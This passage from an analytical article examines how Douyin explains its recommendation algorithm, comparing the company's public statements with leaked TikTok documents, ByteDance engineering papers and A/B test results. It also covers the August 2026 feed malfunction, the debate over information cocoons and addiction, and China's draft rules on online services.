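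Douyin has also been using AI models for more of this work. In September 2026, it announced an AI fact-checking feature and said it would use large language models to simulate groups of users and rate disputed content, according to DoNews's *抖音发布“可信社区守护计划”* (2026). If the simulation is accurate, it could help staff identify a divisive video before real users start arguing over it.

The feed for minors has changed more. According to ifeng's *抖音优化适龄推荐算法* (2026), Douyin announced in July 2026 that a multimodal model, which can process images and sound as well as text, now picks out candidate videos for children. Experts choose from these, and another model assigns each chosen video to an age group. The algorithm then matches videos from this pool to a child's tastes. The pool holds 7.7 million videos and grows by about 6,000 a day, compared with the nearly 100 million daily uploads that Liu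 cited. If sorting videos by meaning counts as understanding, the 2025 statement that the algorithm doesn't understand content is out of date for this part of Douyin.

### Eavesdropping, influencers and information cocoons

Douyin also uses the Safety and Trust Center to answer common suspicions, such as that the app listens through the phone's microphone. It denies spying on users, but accepts that they may feel watched when, for example, they search for pet food in one app and then see ads for it in another. This plausibly explains many of the coincidences people notice, but it may not reassure everyone, since it implies that a search in one app can affect the ads in another without any use of the microphone.

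Some people also suspect that Douyin decides who becomes famous. Douyin answers that users collectively choose influencers. It argues that the algorithm can only predict likes and shares, and that a video has to be good to earn them. It adds that forcing content on people would spoil their experience. According to Douyin, many overnight stars were caught up in a news event or made one video that matched the public mood, and most struggle to keep the attention.

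The answer is partly fair, because no platform can make people enjoy a video. But Douyin decides how videos are judged. Depending on the weights it chooses, the algorithm can favor creators whose videos people save or those whose videos people finish. Staff also limit some videos and promote others, as Liu described.

Douyin has said most about information cocoons. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, gave the company's position in a January 2025 interview, reported by Huanqiu in *抖音副总裁:平台无制造信息茧房动机* (2025). He argued that algorithms don't directly cause cocoons, since every channel of information is limited and most people use several. He also said that Douyin has no commercial reason to create them, because it mainly measures success by whether users are still there months later, and people get bored of a narrow feed. Douyin therefore mixes in search, trending lists and recommendations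 from friends, and lets users turn personalisation off.

Liu made a similar argument about addiction, saying that some users leave because they feel hooked and have gained nothing from their time. The commercial argument is reasonable, and probably right for users who tire of repetition. But it doesn't apply to someone who happily watches the same kind of video for years, who could have a very narrow feed and still keep using Douyin.

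In May 2025 the CAC credited Douyin with a new tool that lets users review what they have recently watched and adjust their preferences, as Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. But an official said some of the platforms' new features didn't work well, much recommended content was still poor, and feeds fell short of what the public expected.

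Douyin's recommendations broke down on the night of 31 August 2026. The newspaper National Business Daily reported in *抖音推荐算法突然大面积错乱* (2026) that many people saw videos unrelated to their interests, and that tapping "not interested" didn't help. A complaint about the feed reached the top of Weibo's trending list with 550 million views. Some users said they had often complained about their information cocoon but didn't want to escape it like this. Customer service told the newspaper that the cause was "system optimisation", and the company had not replied by the time the article appeared.

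## How well Douyin's explanations hold up

Much of what Douyin explained in 2025 was already public. In December 2021, Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, an article for The New York Times, reported on an internal document that explained TikTok's algorithm to employees. Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* gives its title as "TikTok Algo 101". The company confirmed that it was genuine, according to DeepLearning.AI's *What Makes TikTok Tick*. Gizmodo reproduced the scoring formula, which the engineers described as highly simplified:

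score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times didn't define the terms, but P is probably a predicted probability, E an estimate, and V the value TikTok places on the action. Douyin published nearly the same formula in 2025 with different letters.

The main difference is playtime. TikTok's engineers estimated how long a user would watch, so a longer video could earn more points. If each second were worth 0.01 points, a four-minute video that the user was likely to watch halfway would earn 1.2 points for playtime, and a ten-second clip watched to the end would earn 0.1. Douyin's published formula uses only probabilities, such as the chance that someone finishes a video. Douyin may treat viewing time differently from TikTok, or it may have left playtime out to keep the explanation simple.

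TikTok's engineers named four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. They were blunter about the system's purpose than Douyin has been in public. Their "ultimate goal" was more daily active users, which they pursued through retention (whether people come back) and time spent. To keep users from getting bored, they considered a daily limit on videos with the same tag, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*. FlowingData quoted Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for The Times, as calling the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He thought TikTok's advantage came from its huge amount of data and its highly engaged users.

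ByteDance had given a detailed public account even earlier, in January 2018, when its algorithm architect Cao Huanhuan presented the system behind Toutiao. The blogger leehanchung (2020) translated the presentation into English in *Tik Tok Algorithm*. Cao described how recall cuts millions of items to hundreds and ranking then picks dozens. He mentioned combining logistic regression, a simple linear method, with deep neural networks, the idea behind the Wide and Deep model that Douyin later described. He also listed aims that clicks can't measure, such as limiting advertisements, suppressing vulgar content and promoting important news.

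In some ways Cao was more forthcoming than Douyin was in 2025. He explained that Toutiao estimated users' ages from their phone models and the hours when they were active, and that staff from several departments decided together whether to launch a new model. His presentation came four months after the *People's Daily* website attacked recommendation algorithms, so ByteDance was probably already trying to answer official criticism by explaining its algorithm. The CAC still had Toutiao pulled from app stores that April.

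The 2025 explanations list more predicted actions and are about Douyin itself. But ByteDance published no value weights in 2018 or 2025, and The Times reported none in 2021.

### What the engineering papers add

ByteDance's engineers also write research papers for other specialists, and these contain details that Douyin's public website lacks. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RankMixer*, describe a ranking model that handles all the traffic in Douyin's main feed. It has about 1.1 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 16 million in its predecessor. It works in five steps:

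1. It turns the input data, such as the user's identity and history and the video's author, into vectors. The training data had more than 300 types of input.
2. It groups related vectors into 32 blocks, called tokens.
3. It cuts each token into pieces and recombines them across tokens, so that information about the user can interact with information about the video.
4. It processes each token with its own small neural network, which stops common signals from drowning out rare ones.
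5. It repeats the third and fourth steps, averages the results and predicts each action.

Douyin explains the Wide and Deep model to the public, but that model is out of date as a description of how the main feed now ranks videos. The engineers who built RankMixer, a newer model, list Wide and Deep among the earliest efforts in the field, and even the model RankMixer replaced combined two other designs. By July 2025 they had been testing RankMixer for eight months, so the tests began before Douyin opened its Safety and Trust Center. Douyin may still use Wide and Deep at another stage, and it is a reasonable way to teach the basic idea. Several of the same engineers have since published *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), on scaling ranking models up further.

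The engineers also published accuracy figures, which ByteDance left out of its 2022 entry. They tested how well models separate videos that users finish from those they don't. Given one of each, a basic model scored the finished video higher about 86% of the time. The figure fell to 83% when both videos were for the same user, which is a harder comparison. RankMixer improved both figures by about 1%. The engineers reported results for light and heavy users but not by age or region.

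The papers are most useful for showing what ByteDance counts as success. In an A/B test, engineers give a new model to some users and compare them with users who keep the old one. The table shows the gains they reported from such tests for three models.

| Model | Where ByteDance tested it | Use of the app | Other gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMixer | Douyin's main feed | Active days +0.29%; time in app +1.08% | Likes +2.39%; finished videos +1.99%; comments +0.79% |
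| Interest Clock | Douyin's music app | Active days +0.51%; time in app +0.76% | Likes +1.51%; finished plays +0.62%; comments +0.96% |
| LONGER | Advertising and shopping on Douyin | Not reported | Advertiser value +1.2% to +2.2%; orders per user +4.6% to +7.9%; sales per user +5.3% to +6.5% |

For the music app, *Interest Clock* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls active days and time in the app the "main metrics". It says engineers usually treat likes, finished plays and comments as constraints, presumably meaning that a new model shouldn't make them worse.

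Li Liang, a Douyin Group vice-president, said in 2025 that the company mainly measures success by whether users are still using the app months later. The papers partly support him, because they track active days, which measure how often people return. But in the RankMixer test, time in the app rose more than active days, so people spent roughly 0.8% longer in the app on each day they used it, or about half a minute for someone who uses Douyin for an hour a day. ByteDance's engineers reported the extra time as an improvement.

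These results don't prove that Douyin trains its feed to maximise viewing time, because a company can train a model to predict likes and finished videos, then check how the model affects time in the app. But if the company launches the models that do best on that check, its feed will still gradually favour whatever keeps people in the app longer.

Chai, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LONGER* that long user histories make recommendations more varied and help to reduce information cocoons. Their model uses up to 10,000 of a user's past actions. The argument is plausible, because a short history may reflect only a user's latest interest, but their experiments measured accuracy, advertising results and sales rather than variety.

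*Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) applies histories of the same length to Douyin's video recommendations. *Long-Term Interest Clock* (2025), a later version of the music model, needs a year of behaviour records. ByteDance's 2022 entry didn't disclose how long the company keeps such records, but it must keep some from Douyin's music service for at least a year.

### Profiles, tags and content

Douyin's statements about tags seem to conflict. Cao called user tags and content analysis the two cornerstones of Toutiao's system, and ByteDance's 2022 entry mentions user profiles that the system keeps updating. But in April 2025 the Douyin engineer Liu Chang told the Securities Times that the app hardly relies on labelling users or content (*平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, 2025).

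The 2022 and 2025 statements can both be true. A vector that a model has learned from someone's behaviour describes that person's tastes, so it can be a profile even without tags. Cao was talking about an older system, built largely for news. Most news is stale within a day, so Toutiao needed to know an article's subject before many people had read it.

"Hardly" leaves room for exceptions, though. Interest Clock scores genres, moods and languages for each hour of the day, adding points for likes and finished songs and subtracting them for skips and dislikes. It then uses the top three of each. Its data also included gender and age, and the data for LONGER's advertising model included gender. These examples come from music and advertising, and Liu Chang was probably describing the main video feed. But a user who heard him could wrongly conclude that ByteDance doesn't use such information.

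The statements about understanding content concern different parts of Douyin. The 2025 claim that the algorithm doesn't understand content was about predicting behaviour, while the multimodal model announced in July 2026 is used to judge which videos suit children. It assesses how difficult a video is to follow and what values it promotes, according to DoNews's *抖音宣布优化适龄推荐算法，引入多模态大语言模型* (2026). It does this before the recommender predicts what a particular child will like.

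The 2025 statement can therefore still be accurate about the prediction stage, but it was never a good description of the whole platform. ByteDance's Toutiao was already using models to detect pornography and abuse in 2018, so the company had long analysed content before recommending it.

The change to the children's feed may also be smaller than it sounds. At the current rate of 6,000 videos a day, the pool of 7.7 million would have taken three and a half years to fill. Unless Douyin added videos much faster at first, most of the videos were probably in the pool before the upgrade.

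### Checks by outsiders

The Securities Times reported that some people in the market saw certain platforms' disclosures as disguised publicity. These companies announced improvements without explaining their core rules, and insisted that their algorithms were ethical without providing third-party evidence. The newspaper didn't name the platforms. Yang Yong, an investment manager it interviewed, thought Douyin had been unusually open.

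Douyin does fairly well on the first complaint because it has published a formula and named some of its models, though it hasn't published the weights. It does worse on the second because visitors to its open days and online demonstration can learn how a recommender works but can't inspect the one that runs the app.

ByteDance's next publication was closer to publicity. In April 2026 the company issued a "social value report" on Douyin's algorithm, with eight examples of the algorithm's benefits, such as spreading scientific knowledge and bringing customers to shops. Huanqiu's *字节跳动发布2025企业社会责任报告,首次附刊《抖音算法社会价值报告》* (2026) presented the report as a continuation of Douyin's work on transparency. ByteDance chose the examples and all of them are successes, so they are little help in judging how often the algorithm fails.

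Yang also wondered whether information cocoons were so deeply rooted in some platforms' business models that better algorithms could do little about them. Liu Chang was answering the common belief that algorithms favour content users already agree with, and didn't address Yang's doubt. He said Douyin spreads out similar videos, limits how often they appear, draws candidate videos from several of a user's interests and supports niche subjects.

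In a report produced with Tsinghua University, Douyin acknowledges that its model has difficulty with niche subjects. The Workers' Daily noted in *新大众文艺，如何走进“猜你喜欢”* (2026) that these subjects generate little feedback, so the model has less to learn from. Lu Yao, a Douyin manager, told the newspaper that the company was using a separate model for such interests and a separate distribution channel for high-quality content. She didn't give figures for how much either had changed people's feeds.

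To check these answers properly, outsiders would need to record what many users see over several months. Researchers at Peking University have planned a different test, of what happens when people turn personalisation off (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*). They registered a trial with 1,200 users in three equal groups. One group first reads that switching off can help with overuse and, a week later, that it can broaden their sources of information. Another reads the same messages in reverse order, and the control group reads unrelated text of similar length.

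The researchers ask for screenshots to check whether people switch personalisation off, and they measure time spent on Douyin. They survey users a week after the second message and again four weeks later, partly to learn why some turn personalisation back on. The trial can reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share who switch it off, so it could miss a smaller effect.

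The study's registration lists no results. When they appear, they will be better evidence about overuse than about information cocoons, because the researchers ask users which topics they prefer but don't record which videos appear in their feeds.

### The malfunction and the claim of control

During the malfunction of 31 August and 1 September 2026, National Business Daily contacted Douyin's customer service as an ordinary user. The agent blamed "system optimisation" and couldn't say when the feed would recover. The newspaper also cited reports of blank search pages and private messages that wouldn't send.

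Douyin had spent more than a year explaining how its algorithm normally works, but its customer service gave only "system optimisation" as the reason it had stopped working. The phrase could mean a faulty new model, a change to the weights or a failure in the systems that supply user data. Search and messages also had trouble, which suggests a fault beyond the recommender, though the problems may have had separate causes.

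Two months later the pseudonymous Douyin employee Liu Xiao assured Huxiu that the algorithm was controllable. Staff can intervene in many ways, but the September failure showed that it can still behave in ways the company doesn't intend. Huxiu also pointed out that the algorithm had spread false rumours, including one that the family behind the fashion brand Valentino were Manchu nobles.

Huxiu noted that a company able to control its algorithm may not be willing to pay for that control. Asked whether commercial goals conflict with governing content, Liu called the idea a typical misunderstanding. He said, without giving numbers, that hostile comments make up a tiny share of all comments, that users see them even less often, and that controversial events account for very little of Douyin's traffic.

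### The dispute over addiction

Officials have complained about addiction for years. TechNode's *How does the ByteDance algorithm work* (2019) mentioned that the authorities had criticised Toutiao as "addictive". The issue came up again in autumn 2026, after the data company QuestMobile reported that ByteDance's apps accounted for more than 40% of the time people in China spent on the top 50 apps in July, up 7.3 percentage points from a year earlier. Much of the criticism concerned Hongguo, ByteDance's app for short dramas, whose users average 150 minutes a day.

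On 7 November, People's Daily Online published three commentaries, *人民网三评“字节时间”之争* (2026), citing figures that the number of mobile internet users in China had grown by only 0.9% in a year, while time per person had grown by 6.5%. Platforms were therefore competing for more of the same people's waking hours. People's Daily Online argued that autoplay and endless scrolling make it easy to stay, while leaving takes a decision. It credited Hongguo with dropping the coins it had used to reward viewing and adding reminders to rest, but wanted verifiable rules for the whole industry.

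The website blamed the algorithm's weights, arguing that platforms had long optimised mainly for viewing time and interaction, which favours emotional content over serious content. It proposed, among other things, turning autoplay off by default and giving "mainstream" content a stable weight. The stable weight would give the state more influence over the feed and wouldn't necessarily make people watch less.

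In the Huxiu interview, Liu cited user surveys for his claim that feeling hooked drives people away from Douyin. ByteDance's engineering results fit his account, since people who got the new ranking model came back on more days and stayed longer. The results fit the critics' account equally well, because a more addictive feed would also bring people back more often. The largest gains came from light users, who spent 3.6% more time in the app. They may have found better videos or begun to form a habit.

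Data on whether people were glad they had spent the time would help settle this. Liu said Douyin regularly surveys users about their satisfaction, but he gave no results. The Peking University researchers plan to ask participants about their well-being and how efficiently they work, which could provide some independent evidence.

In Beijing Review's *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (2026), Pan Gaofeng of the Xinmin Evening News argued that algorithm filings and impact assessments should cover whether an app's design encourages excessive screen time. The Provisions already ban models that lead users into addiction, but contain no test for it. Pan's proposal would give officials something specific to check, and it would work better if companies had to submit their A/B test results, which already record how each change affects time in the app.

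### The draft rules of July 2026

The CAC is also revising China's general rules for online services. It published a second draft, the *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), on 3 July and took comments until 2 August. Article 26 would forbid anyone to disrupt online information services by practices such as deleting, blocking, demoting or algorithmically recommending information. The main target is probably manipulation, since the article also lists fake accounts, bought clicks and rigged trending lists. Read literally, though, it could cover much of what Douyin does every day.

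Platforms would have to monitor unusual data and have people recheck suspicious cases. When they found a violation, they would have to stop it, keep records and report it to the authorities. Under Article 25, they would also have to keep harmful material, such as sensational treatment of emergencies or major criminal cases, out of prominent places. Douyin would therefore need more checks before or after its model scores a video, but neither article covers how long people watch.

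Article 19 could matter more for children because it would require platforms to verify the identity of users who are minors. Douyin's algorithm for minors starts only after someone turns on minors' mode and enters a date of birth, so a child using the ordinary feed doesn't get its protection. Pan wants such modes to start as soon as a platform identifies a young user. Article 19 would help Douyin identify young users, but it wouldn't require the app to switch modes automatically.
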